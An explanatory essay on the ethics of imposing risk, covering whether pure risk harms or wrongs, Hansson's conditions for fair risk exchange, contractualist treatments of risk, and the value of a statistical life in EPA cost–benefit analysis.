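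The consequentialist can reproduce the rights theorist's verdict by giving each agent a separate ranking of outcomes, in which that agent's own violations count for much more than anyone else's. The encyclopedia notes that utilities can reflect such considerations because an outcome can include the agent's identity, but that standard forms of consequentialism exclude them. A consequentialist who does this no longer ranks outcomes by how good they are impartially, and has only restated the rights theorist's answer in different notation.

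If the consequentialist keeps a single ranking for everyone, her theory is a rival to a theory of rights and gives a different answer in the manager's case. She can then meet Hansson's demand that consent should matter, if she can explain what is bad about the exposure. This is easy if the neighbour dies, falls ill or lives in fear. It is much harder if the neighbour stays healthy and never finds out, because she must then say what is worse about the world, other than that somebody took a risk.

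## Whether a risk that harms nobody can still wrong someone

Hansson's argument requires that imposing a risk matters in some way beyond the possible harm and its probability. A case in which no harm results is a good test of this. Suppose a woman is asleep when her housemate points a revolver at her, with one bullet in its six chambers, and pulls the trigger once. The chamber is empty. The housemate never does it again, and nobody ever finds out. *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen 2022) uses a case like this to discuss *pure risk*, a risk imposed on someone without causing injury, fear or any other material effect.

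Almost everyone thinks the housemate acted wrongly, and a consequentialist who ranks prospects by expected value can agree. Before she pulled the trigger, her act had a 1 in 6 chance of killing someone and offered only a thrill in return.

The two sides disagree if the act has a benefit. Suppose a billionaire will pay for an operation that saves a stranger's life if the housemate pulls the trigger once. Pulling the trigger then saves one life for certain, with an expected loss of a sixth of a life, so it has the higher expected value if all deaths count equally. If the chamber is empty, the stranger lives and the sleeper is no worse off in any way she could notice. Many people would still say the sleeper has a complaint. Philosophers disagree about whether the danger harmed her, wronged her without harming her, or did nothing to her.

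### Being at risk as a harm

Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, calls the first of these answers the *Harm View* and separates two versions of it, one in which being at risk is itself a loss of well-being and one in which it is bad because of its harmful consequences, such as fear and disruption. Those consequences cannot explain what is wrong in the roulette case, because the sleeper never learns of the risk. The case therefore tests whether being at risk can itself be a loss of well-being.

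The main defenders of this claim follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that to harm someone is to set back one of her legitimate interests. They therefore need to find an interest that an unnoticed danger sets back.

Claire Finkelstein proposed in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks. She argues, as Rowe (2021) explains in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, that people prefer not to face a chance of harm, and that thwarting this preference lowers their welfare. One objection is that only informed preferences matter to welfare, and a fully informed sleeper would know that the chamber was empty and so would not mind. Bowen answers that someone can be fully informed about the odds without knowing the result.

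Bowen has a different objection. Suppose a man wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. If it snows but he never goes skiing, the snow does him no good. Most people similarly want to avoid danger only because they want to avoid injury, so a danger that doesn't injure them doesn't make them worse off. Bowen also imagines a woman who would be so well compensated for an injury that she does not mind whether she suffers it. It would be odd if she still minded the risk.

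Some people seem to care about chances for their own sake, as Stefánsson and Bradley's mountaineer does. But if only this kind of desire counts, the roulette harms only the sleepers who have it, although playing it on anyone else seems just as wrong. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou has since defended the desire-based account against its critics.

John Oberdiek appeals to autonomy instead. He argues that a person needs an adequate range of acceptable options to direct her own life, and that a risk can remove some of them. If someone lays a trap on a path, she takes away your option of walking there safely, even if you never go near it. Likewise, if someone shoots at you and the bullet passes to your left, she takes away your option of safely stepping that way.

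This explains why living among many hidden dangers would be bad, but it fits the roulette case poorly because the sleeper is not choosing anything. Oberdiek could reply that staying in bed had become unsafe, but this would not help with a baby or a person in a coma, and playing roulette on them is no better. *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani 2017) adds that the account misses what is serious about an attempted murder. The victim's complaint is that someone tried to kill her, and the lost chance to step left is incidental.

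Placani thinks the interest at stake is dignity. Someone who exposes another person to danger to harm her treats her as a target and denies her equal moral standing, which Placani counts as a harm even if the victim is in a coma and the shot misses. Placani limits her main argument to people who aim at harm, and contrasts them with a man who puts obstacles on a racetrack to make the race more exciting. The housemate resembles this man, since she plays for the thrill and may hope the chamber is empty. Placani says reckless acts can also damage dignity but does not try to determine which.

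### Was the sleeper ever in danger?

All three accounts assume that the sleeper was at risk, but the 1 in 6 chance describes what the housemate knew. The bullet was in another chamber when the housemate pulled the trigger, and anyone who had looked inside the revolver would have known it would not fire.

Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence that a reasonable person would use, so he can say that the risk was 1 in 6. Rowe objects with a case in which Beth plays Russian roulette on Adam without his noticing. She reasonably believes that she has loaded a live bullet, but it is a blank. On her evidence, Adam has a 1 in 6 chance of dying, although the gun could not have hurt him. Rowe concludes that this risk exists only in Beth's mind and so cannot set back Adam's interests. Similarly, someone who mistakenly believes she has laid a trap on a path has not closed the path, as a real trap would.

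Finkelstein and Placani rely on relative frequencies, which do not depend on what anyone believes. About one in six pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette fires a bullet. But none does when an empty chamber is lined up with the barrel, so the risk depends on which group of cases we choose. Adler (2003) argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* that regulators have no normative basis for using frequency-based risk.

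Rowe raises a further problem if the world is *deterministic*, meaning that earlier events fix everything that happens later. In his example, a gun pointed at Adam will fire if a lottery machine draws ball 13 out of twenty. A perfect predictor works out from earlier causes that the machine will draw a different ball. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to remove the risk. Rowe argues that if the risk were itself a harm, removing it would be worth paying something.

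Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that Rowe has the wrong account of objective probability. Stefánsson takes it to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed about the relevant facts as possible. Like temperature, this probability depends on facts in the world, and it can make an activity unsafe for someone who knows nothing about it. If a perfect prediction is possible, the probability of number 13 is zero, so Adam faces no risk and there is nothing to pay for. If no perfect prediction is possible, he may be in real danger even in a deterministic world.

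This reply may save the claim that some pure risks are harms, but it does not clearly apply to the roulette. Someone could have checked which chamber held a bullet, so when the housemate pulled the trigger, the best-informed judgment was that the sleeper would live, whether or not the world is deterministic. At most, the sleeper was in danger earlier, while the cylinder was spinning, and only if nobody could have predicted where it would stop. But it would be strange if the housemate's offence against her ended before the trigger moved.

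### Counting the danger twice

If pure risk is nevertheless a harm, it belongs in the outcomes alongside pain and illness. The consequentialist has left it out of her calculation, but she can add it. It is harder for her to decide how to count the risk when the injury also occurs.

Bowen imagines that one person has a 0.5 chance of an electric shock and another has a 0.25 chance of the same shock. Suppose the shock is a harm of 100, and being at risk is itself a harm of 50 for the first person and 25 for the second. If both receive the shock, their total harms are 150 and 125. But they seem to have suffered equally. If lightning strikes two people, we do not think one is worse off because she was more likely to be struck.

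Finkelstein and Placani answer that if the injury occurs, the harm of the risk becomes part of the harm of the injury and does not add to it. Placani compares the risk to a seed that becomes part of the plant. On this view, each victim suffers a harm of 100 if the shock occurs. If it does not, the first person suffers a harm of 50 and the second a harm of 25. Bowen objects that the same shock then makes the first person only 50 worse off but the second 75 worse off. He also sees no principled reason why the harm of a risk should last only if the injury never happens.

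Absorption has an awkward effect on Hansson's complaint about distribution too. Let death be a harm of 1, and let *g*(*p*) be the harm of surviving a risk *p* of death. A person exposed to that risk has an expected harm of

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *g*(*p*).

In the milder version of the gas leak, with a risk of 0.9 for one person or 0.01 for each of a hundred, setting *g*(*p*) = *p* gives an expected harm of 0.99 for the one person and 1.99 for the hundred. The gap is now 1, whereas the gap in expected deaths was only 0.1. Counting risk as a harm strengthens the case for concentrating the danger on one person, because the ninety-nine or so survivors among the hundred are also harmed. No other function would reverse this as long as being at risk is never worse than dying, because the one person's expected harm would be at most 1 and the hundred's total would be at least 1.

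The consequentialist could spare the one person if she counted the harm of being at risk even when the person dies, instead of treating it as absorbed by the harm of death. If the harm of being at risk is *p*², the total expected harm is then 1.71 for him and 1.01 for the hundred. But she must then accept that two people who die in the same way can suffer different amounts of harm because they faced different risks.

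### A wrong without a harm

Stephen Perry denies that risk is a harm but allows that imposing it can violate a right. In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), he distinguishes core interests, such as life, health and dignity, from second-order interests that derive from them. The sleeper has a core interest in staying alive, which gives her a second-order interest in other people not endangering her life. Perry thinks only a setback to a core interest is a harm, but a second-order interest can still justify a right because protecting it usually helps protect the core interest behind it. Similarly, he thinks that if someone promises you she will turn a pirouette and secretly doesn't, she violates your right without harming you.

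Placani objects that Perry assumes his conclusion by supposing that the risk sets back no core interest. They disagree less than this suggests, since Perry accepts that exposing someone to risk may also subject her to indignity. Perry asks whether any harm remains apart from the indignity, and Rowe's example of the blank suggests that none does. Beth insults Adam just as much with a blank as with a bullet, so if the insult harms him, that harm doesn't depend on any real chance of his death.

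Perry's view also makes questions about evidence easier to answer. A harm must happen to the sleeper, but a duty can depend on what the housemate had reason to believe, just as Jill's duty to prescribe drug A depended on her evidence. So the housemate can have wronged the sleeper even if the bullet was never going to fire. The view avoids counting the danger twice, too. As Bowen notes, we can say that the person with the greater chance of a shock suffered the greater wrong, although both suffered the same harm.

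According to Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, David McCarthy and Michael Zimmerman measure the strength of a right against risk by the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. The sleeper's right against a 1 in 6 chance of death is then a sixth as strong as her right against certain death. A driver who imposes a tiny risk on pedestrians infringes only very weak rights, and a good enough reason for the journey can justify doing so.

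If pure risk is a wrong but not a harm, a consequentialist who counts only well-being has nothing bad to count when the gun does not fire. To count the wrong, she must rank outcomes as worse when they include the violation of a right, which brings its own difficulties. But if wrongs to different people add up, McCarthy and Zimmerman's measure works like the proportional penalty for missing consent, and she can replace that penalty with a larger one for deaths. In the billionaire's case, she can tell the housemate not to pull the trigger if she counts the sleeper's death as more than six times as bad as the stranger's. She would then need to count the wrong to a surviving sleeper only for other purposes, such as deciding whether the housemate owes the sleeper an apology. Pure risk poses a deeper problem for expected value only if the wrong does not shrink in proportion to the probability of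 harm.

### A fault in the agent

Another possibility is that the housemate did nothing to the sleeper, and her only fault was her willingness to gamble with his life for fun. Rowe quotes Parr and Slavny's remark that many pure risks "exist only in the mind of the risk-taker", but he thinks that she does wrong the sleeper.

The case of the blank supports this view, because Beth's attitude and fault seem the same whether or not the bullet is live. So does the opposite case, in which the housemate reasonably believes that the revolver is a toy. The sleeper is in just as much danger, but we would hardly blame the housemate.

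But an attitude alone is not enough to explain the wrong. If the housemate had only daydreamed about playing roulette, she might have had the same contempt for the sleeper, but the sleeper would have much less to complain about. Placani accepts this and holds that thoughts alone cannot violate anyone's dignity. Bowen also argues that disrespect cannot explain our duty not to expose people to such dangers, because that duty is what makes playing roulette on someone disrespectful. The view also has trouble explaining why it seems that only the sleeper could forgive the housemate, when anyone who found out could condemn her.

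If these objections fail and pure risk neither harms nor wrongs anyone, the consequentialist can repeat her reply about the two bricks. She can say that the original roulette was wrong because its prospect was terrible, that the housemate is to blame for her attitude, and that the moral assessment needs nothing more. In the billionaire's case, she can say that a sleeper who wakes unhurt has no complaint.

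Hansson would then lose one support for his argument, but not the whole argument. The repairman objects to being ordered into the machine-room because of what may happen to him and who gets to decide. He can object before anyone knows whether he will survive, and his objection does not depend on whether people who survive a danger have been harmed.

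## Consent and fair exchange as conditions for imposing risk

If the repairman can object before anyone knows whether he will survive, a theory of risk might start from his objection instead of from a formula for prospects. Hansson starts there, assuming that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. It must often be overridden, or nobody could drive or run a factory. The *exemption problem* is the question of when it is overridden.

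The new question changes what a person imposing a risk must justify. In ordinary risk analysis, a company may endanger Ms Smith if the total benefits of its activity outweigh the total risks. Under Hansson's approach, it must give sufficient reasons for exposing her to the risk. He describes this as a move from the noun "risk" to the verb "to risk", and he thinks the two perspectives have often clashed in public debate. Supporters of nuclear energy emphasised how small the risks were, while opponents questioned the act of risking a calamity.

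### Five rules

Hansson reaches his answer by testing five rules. The simplest is that a risk is acceptable if a benefit outweighs it. This rule would allow the polluting Swedish factory, however little its neighbours gained.

He next requires that the person at risk receive the greater benefit. But a resident of Stockholm gains nothing when strangers drive, even though they might hit her or their exhaust might make her ill. Under this condition, she could stop them from driving, they could stop her, and the same reasoning would rule out almost all technology.

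The third rule adds an exception for shared risks. If everyone may drive, each person bears a risk from the others and may impose the same risk on them, and we can suppose everyone gains overall. Hansson objects that the rule lets people exchange "apples for apples, but not apples for pears". Suppose a factory near your home makes product A, which you never use, and its emissions slightly endanger your health. A distant factory makes product B, which you use, and endangers someone living near it who uses A but not B. You may both gain overall, but the rule forbids both factories because the risks differ.

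To allow such exchanges, the fourth rule accepts any risk that is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Hansson imagines a society with two classes of workers. The higher class leads a protected life, while the lower class does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. The rule permits this system because it works to everyone's advantage.

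Hansson's fifth rule also requires the system to be equitable, so that each person who bears its risks receives a fair share of its advantages. He calls this a preliminary proposal that needs further specification. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he adds that such a system can be required to remove, or compensate for, social inequalities caused by disease and disability. He has also proposed that agents deliberate about particular decisions through *hypothetical retrospection*, in which they imagine looking back on a choice after each of its possible outcomes.

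### Why agreement is not enough

We should ask people for their consent to some risks, such as those of surgery. But requiring actual consent for every risk leads to Hansson's society of stalemates, in which any resident can stop anyone from driving. Even a resident who did not mind the danger could refuse until the driver paid him.

Hypothetical consent removes the veto, but the result then depends on how the imagined parties make decisions. Suppose they must decide, without knowing who they will be, whether to allow a chemical that will benefit 999,999 people in a million by 1 unit each and kill the other, who loses 600,000 units. Parties who maximise expected utility, as Harsanyi supposed, will allow it, because its expected value to each of them is about 0.4 units. Parties who follow maximin will ban it, as will parties who use Buchak's formula with the risk function *p*², which gives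 the chemical a score of about −0.2.

Hansson also objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that not knowing one's place in society is very different from the uncertainties people actually face. A woman who lives beside a chemical plant knows who she is and wants to know what the plant may do to her. In his view, pretending not to know who we are does not help us judge such a risk.

### Justifying a risk before and after

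*Contractualists*, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, instead ask which principles no individual could reasonably reject. They compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add them up, so small benefits to many people cannot outweigh a terrible loss to one.

To deal with risk, contractualists must decide when people make their complaints. *Ex post contractualists* consider what people will end up with under a principle. As Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Scanlon originally defended this version. *Ex ante contractualists* consider each person's prospects when the principle is adopted.

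Johann Frick compares the two with cases in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. Three vaccines feature in these cases:

- Vaccine 1 will save every child, but the virus will paralyse one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 will leave 999,000 children unharmed but will certainly fail for 1,000 children whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

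If only vaccines 1 and 3 are available, ex ante and ex post contractualists both choose vaccine 1, because losing one's life grounds a stronger complaint than losing the use of a leg. They disagree about vaccine 2. Suppose a small risk of death is better for a child than certain paralysis of a leg. Vaccine 2 then gives every child a better prospect than vaccine 1, so nobody has an ex ante complaint against it. But about a thousand children will die if vaccine 2 is used, and an ex post contractualist gives their complaints the same force as those of the children whom vaccine 3 would fail to protect.

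Frick defends the ex ante verdict by dividing the policy into separate gambles. If a doctor had only one child to treat, vaccine 2 would be the right choice. The same is true of each of the other children, so it is hard to see why treating them all this way would be wrong.

The doctors can truthfully tell the parents of a child who dies that they gave her the best prospect available. The parents can reply that the doctors expected about a thousand deaths and could have prevented them all. The doctors' answer also depends on their not knowing which children would die. If vaccine 2 fails because of an undiscovered gene, a test for that gene on the day before the vaccinations would turn the case into a choice between vaccines 1 and 3. The doctors would then have to use vaccine 1, even though the test would not change what the vaccines do to any child.

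The ex ante view is even less attractive when some people bear a risk for the sake of others. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discusses a case from Michael Otsuka in which officials must release a hazard over either Florida or California. If they release it over Florida, a man called Bob Johnson will certainly lose a leg. If they release it over California, forty million people will each face a small risk of death. If exactly one Californian will die, each faces a risk of 1 in 40 million and so has a much weaker complaint than Bob. The ex ante contractualist therefore releases the hazard over California, and one person dies so that Bob can keep his leg. With vaccine 2, by contrast, each child takes a risk for her own benefit.

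The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often accept small risks of death for minor benefits, for example to save half an hour by cycling to a shop instead of walking. If everyone may impose similar risks on others, a few people will die and many will enjoy small conveniences. Those who die have the strongest complaints, so an ex post contractualist seems committed to forbidding risks that most people would willingly accept.

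*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents a dilemma for contractualists. Most public policy is difficult to justify if they allow ex post objections, but if they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost–benefit analysis. Fried (2012) is harsher in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, arguing that many contractualist principles add up harms and benefits under another name, and that the rest work only in odd cases and would prohibit all action if applied to everyday risks. The Bob Johnson case shows that ex ante contractualism can differ from adding up harms, but the difference counts against it.

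Compensation is another difficulty for ex ante contractualists. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that they cannot explain why society owes compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices. If a rule that permits driving was in a pedestrian's interest before anyone was hurt, she seems to have no complaint when a car hits her. Ex ante contractualists might answer that adding compulsory insurance to the rule would have improved everyone's prospects further. This is plausible when money can make up for much of the injury, but it doesn't justify compensation when insurance would have cost people more than it was worth to them in advance.

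### Thresholds, compensation and paralysis

Like Hansson, other defenders of a right against risk need to avoid forbidding everything. In Smith (2024), *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, the standard example is making toast. There is perhaps a one-in-billions chance that a toaster might start a fire that kills a neighbour, but the neighbour has no right that you refrain from making toast.

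One strategy is to limit the right to risks above a threshold. In one of Smith's two examples against it, the threshold is 1 in 500,000. Someone picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, then spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping person. The risk is 1 in 600,000, so the threshold permits it, yet the person seems to have a serious complaint.

The other example, from David McCarthy, shows the same preference for spreading risks that Huemer criticised. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, exposing one neighbour to a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm, or in a river, exposing a million people to a 1 in a million risk each. If the threshold lies between these two levels of risk, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's right, although dumping in the river has about a 63 per cent chance of harming somebody if the risks are independent.

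McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, abandons the threshold and accepts that every imposed risk infringes a right. He avoids paralysis by denying that rights are absolute. If you are away and I will die without a little of a drug you own, I may take it. I still infringe your property right and must compensate you later. Likewise, I may expose you to a risk if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on you. Since McCarthy measures that burden by the expected harm, a trivial risk needs only a trivial justification.

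Smith objects that this makes infringing rights too easy to justify, since even a desire for toast can be enough. It also fails to distinguish making toast from firing one of the 100,000 revolvers for an equal amount of pleasure. McCarthy suggests that the shooter intends to impose a risk, whereas the person making toast only foresees one. In reply, Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who fires the revolver only because somebody has offered him toast to do it. He has no wish to endanger anyone, but what he does is hardly better. Smith proposes considering how abnormal the harm would be as well as how probable it is. A toaster starts a fatal fire only if something goes wrong, whereas a randomly chosen revolver can contain a bullet without any malfunction.

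Sune Holm argues that neither a threshold nor a duty of compensation avoids paralysis. A threshold would avoid it, but no one has adequately explained where the threshold should be. A duty to compensate everyone she endangers would paralyze a driver again, because she would have to find each person along her route, estimate the risk and pay. She could instead pay only the people she injures, but then those who escape injury would receive nothing for the infringement of their rights, and she could never compensate anyone she kills. Compulsory insurance is more practical, but it depends on a system of shared rules, which is what Hansson proposes.

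Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights* that each of us has a right that others not impose risks of relevant harm on us without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. He distinguishes risks that we could not generally prohibit without inappropriately restricting freedom from risks that we could not generally permit without inappropriately damaging well-being. Only the latter need a special justification, which explains why nobody has to justify making toast. But deciding what counts as "inappropriate" still requires weighing freedom against safety.

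### What counts as an advantage?

Hansson's final rule has a similar gap. To decide whether a system works to Ms Smith's advantage, someone must compare its benefits to her with the chance that it will kill her. This is the mixture appraisal problem for a single person. If we solve it by multiplying values by probabilities, we are using expected value again, except that a gain to someone else can no longer make up for her loss.

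A person exposed to risk may also reject expected value as a way to judge risks in her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a government that can either reduce air pollution, which would lengthen lives by six months on average and affect everyone fairly evenly, or prevent fatal traffic accidents, which would lengthen lives by three months on average. A sufficiently risk-averse person will prefer safer roads. Hansson's rule does not specify whether her advantage depends on her own attitude to risk or on one that everybody shares.

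Whether the exchange is fair also depends on when it is assessed. Suppose that leaks like the one in the chemical factory happen once in 100,000 years, and that repairmen must attend them. A repairman's yearly risk of dying in one is 9 in a million, and good pay could easily make the job advantageous to him. On the day of a leak, his risk of dying is 0.9, and no salary is likely to be enough. The rule permits the manager to order him in if she applies it to the job he accepted, but probably not if she applies it to his situation that day.

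People also need a common measure to exchange different kinds of risk fairly. The neighbours of the two factories might face different diseases with different probabilities, and the obvious way to compare these risks is to multiply severity by probability. Economists often look for a common measure in the extra wages workers accept for dangerous jobs. Hansson could leave the terms of exchange to public negotiation, but the parties would still need some idea of what each risk was worth.

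### A consequentialist version of the same system

A consequentialist can reply that she would adopt much the same system. *Rule consequentialists* judge acts by the rules that would have the best consequences if everyone adopted them. They can support traffic laws, safety standards and compulsory insurance, because people who can rely on such rules are safer and can plan their lives. This leaves open whether their reasons also lead to Hansson's condition of equity.

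Suppose his two classes of workers are equally large, and that everyone would have a well-being of 10 outside society. The society can choose among three systems, which give each person the following expected well-being:

| System | Higher class | Lower class | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | 60 | 11 | 71 | 11.06 |
| Safer work | 40 | 25 | 65 | 11.32 |
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | 60 | 10.95 |

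A utilitarian chooses dangerous work, which Hansson's rule excludes. An ex ante prioritarian who uses square roots chooses safer work. Hansson's rule does not settle the choice between safer work and equal shares until someone defines an equitable share, so the prioritarian gives the more definite answer here.

Disagreement remains about people whom a system leaves worse off. Suppose car traffic raises the well-being of a hundred people from 10 to 20, but one woman's severe reaction to exhaust fumes lowers hers from 10 to 9. Utilitarians and prioritarians both approve of the traffic. Hansson's rule forbids it unless the others can give her something that makes the whole system advantageous to her, which seems a reasonable demand when they gain so much. But if nothing they could offer would be enough, Hansson must either let one person's illness stop the traffic or let a large enough benefit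 to others override her right.

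## The value of a statistical life and cost–benefit analysis

Governments often accept a danger to some people when the benefit to others is large enough, and many use money to judge whether it is. In a *cost–benefit analysis*, officials estimate the effects of a policy, give each effect a money value and add up the values. For risks of death, they multiply the expected number of deaths by a standard sum, the *value of a statistical life*. Hansson's objection to expected value therefore applies to calculations that influence decisions about roads, drinking water and air.

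### What the figure means

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the sum with an example in its *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to reduce their chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. If they all received this reduction, the expected number of deaths among them would fall by one. Together they would pay

100,000 × $100 = $10 million,

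so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. Dividing $100 by the reduction in one person's risk, 0.00001, gives the same answer.

An analyst can then apply the figure to other risks. If a rule reduces the risk of death by 1 in 200,000 for each of two million people, it prevents ten deaths on average, and she counts this as a benefit of $100 million.

The EPA's rules usually reduce a person's yearly risk of dying by 1 in 1,000 at most, and the figure is meant for changes of about that size. The EPA emphasises that it does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Most people who would pay $100 to remove a tiny risk do not have $10 million. The usual name can make officials sound as if they are demanding "your money or your life", so the EPA has proposed "value of mortality risk reduction" instead.

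Economists used to value a life mainly by the earnings lost when someone died, which gave almost no value to the life of a retired person. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968) that they should ask what people would pay to reduce their own risks. The EPA rarely put a money value on the benefits of its rules until the mid-1980s. One of its first detailed attempts, a 1984 analysis of limits on airborne particles, drew on six studies of wages.

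### Wages and surveys

Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that are otherwise similar. Suppose two jobs differ only in that one has an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more per year. Workers who choose the riskier job accept the extra danger for $10 million per expected death.

Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists use statistical methods to separate the pay for danger from the pay for everything else. Their estimate will be too high if they don't account for dangerous jobs also being dirty or exhausting. If the people who take these jobs mind danger less than most people do, the estimate will be too low for the general public. Accident statistics may also misstate the danger of a particular job, or differ from what the workers believe about it.

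The alternative is to ask people in a survey what they would pay for a reduction in risk. Surveys can cover pollution as well as accidents at work, and can include people who have no job. But respondents do not have to pay what they say they would, and many struggle with very small probabilities. They often name much the same sum for reductions of different sizes. Someone who says she would pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, and the same amount to remove a risk of 2 in 100,000, values a statistical life at $10 million in her first answer and $5 million in her second.

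The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) lists the 26 estimates behind the agency's value of a statistical life. The 21 that use wages range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars and average about $11.7 million. The five that use surveys range from $2.69 million to $8.51 million and average about $6.2 million. The EPA fits a statistical distribution to all 26 and uses its mean, $10.7 million. It concedes that the wage studies may contain considerable measurement error, and that all the studies, which date from 1974 to 1991, may reflect outdated attitudes to risk. Much more evidence now exists, and the Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Mortality Valuation In Policy Assessment* (July 2026) draws on 277 studies.

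Official values of a statistical life differ. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates for changes in prices and incomes. Its figure for 2022 was $12.5 million, about 17 per cent above the EPA's for the same year. From 2004 to 2008, the EPA's air pollution office used a lower figure than the rest of the agency. The UK Treasury also has analysts put a money value on reductions in the risk of death, which it calls the "value of a prevented fatality".

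### A limit on soot

In March 2024, the EPA lowered its annual limit on fine particles in the air from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. These particles are small enough to penetrate deep into the lungs. The EPA projected that in 2032 the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and 290,000 lost workdays. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Will Stop Considering Pollution's Cost to Health* (2026), the EPA estimated net benefits of up to $46 billion, and up to $77 of benefits for every dollar spent.

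These figures imply a cost of about $0.6 billion, since a policy that returns 77 times its cost has net benefits of 76 times its cost. At $10.7 million each, 4,500 deaths come to

4,500 × $10.7 million = $48 billion,

which is close to the implied total benefit of about $46.6 billion. The two numbers need not match exactly, because the EPA tells its analysts to adjust for rising incomes and to discount benefits that arrive later. But the comparison shows that almost all the benefit comes from deaths prevented.

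The limit passes the cost–benefit test easily, and it would still pass if each life were valued much lower. If it prevents 4,500 deaths for $0.6 billion, it costs about $134,000 per death prevented, a tenth of the lowest estimate in the EPA's list. The projection of 4,500 deaths is an upper figure, but if preventing a death is valued at $10.7 million, the limit would need to prevent only about 57 to cover its cost.

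However, the EPA could not legally choose the limit this way, because the Clean Air Act prohibits cost–benefit analysis in setting air quality standards. Only one federal environmental law, the Safe Drinking Water Act, explicitly calls for it. The EPA did the calculation because a presidential order requires one for any regulation expected to affect the economy by $100 million or more. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026), the agency told a court in November 2025 that its own limit was unlawful. A federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the limit in June 2026, according to Jones's *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (2026), which cites a tracker at Harvard.

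### Benefits to some, risks to others

If the new limit had cost $60 billion, it would have failed the test. People would have kept dying from particles that other people's factories and power stations released, because preventing the pollution would have been too expensive. Hansson objects to adding up risks and benefits for this reason.

Suppose a factory exposes each of 100,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and brings its owners and customers $12 million. One expected death counts as a loss of $10 million, so the factory passes the cost–benefit test by $2 million. It could pay every neighbour $100 and still make a gain, but the test does not require it to pay anybody. The EPA acknowledges that passing means only that the people who gain could "in principle" compensate the people who lose, and therefore advises policymakers to consider the distribution separately. Under Hansson's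 rule of fair exchange, by contrast, the neighbours must actually receive some benefit.

The $100 is also the wrong measure if the neighbours have a right to clean air. It is what each neighbour would pay to remove the risk, which depends on how much money she has. If the factory needs her permission, the relevant sum is what she would accept to put up with the risk, which may be much more. An analyst who uses the first sum for a new danger treats safety as something the neighbours must buy from the factory.

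Wage studies have a related weakness. A worker with only two job offers, one dangerous and one that will not cover her rent, may accept the danger for very little extra pay, say $1,000. Her choice shows that she prefers the dangerous job to her only alternative, but it doesn't show that $1,000 is fair payment for the risk. If many workers are in her position, an analyst who relies on their wages will base everyone else's level of protection on these workers' lack of alternatives.

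The EPA reduces the effect of poverty by using one figure for everybody, whatever their age or income, so a death in a poor district counts as much as a death in a rich one. But a uniform figure can harm poor people if they have to pay for the protection. Suppose a new treatment for drinking water removes a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from each household member and adds $80 per person to the bill. An analyst who values the reduction at $100 approves the treatment. Residents who would pay only $30, because they need the rest for food, are worse off by their own judgment. Giving them the money instead would help them more, but a water regulator usually can't do so.

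A single figure also assigns the same value to a risk that a worker accepted and an equal risk that a factory imposed on her neighbours. The EPA lists eight features that affect how people regard a danger, including whether it is voluntary, controllable or catastrophic. It notes that people generally consider risks at work more voluntary than risks from pollution, so a figure derived from wages may not suit pollution. The EPA makes no correction for this, because researchers disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect.

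An analyst could apply the proportional penalty for missing consent by valuing each death from an unaccepted risk at, say, $30 million. The neighbours would still have no right to refuse, since a factory that brought its customers $31 million in benefits for each expected death could go ahead.

### The person who will die

John Broome made a more radical objection in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). Suppose that the factory is certain to kill exactly one of the 100,000 neighbours, but nobody knows which. Before it opens, each would accept $100 for her share of the risk, so $10 million seems to be full compensation. But no finite sum would compensate the one who will die. If an official discovered her name, the factory would fail the test, although its effects would be the same. Broome thought it wrong for the value of a death to depend on whether anyone knows who will die.

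Defenders of cost–benefit analysis reply that officials must choose the policy before anyone can identify the victim. At that time, every neighbour faces a small risk, and the sum reflects her own valuation of that risk. People also treat a small risk as very different from certain death. *Valuing Life* points out that society disapproves of suicide but accepts a person's choice of a small car over a larger, safer one.

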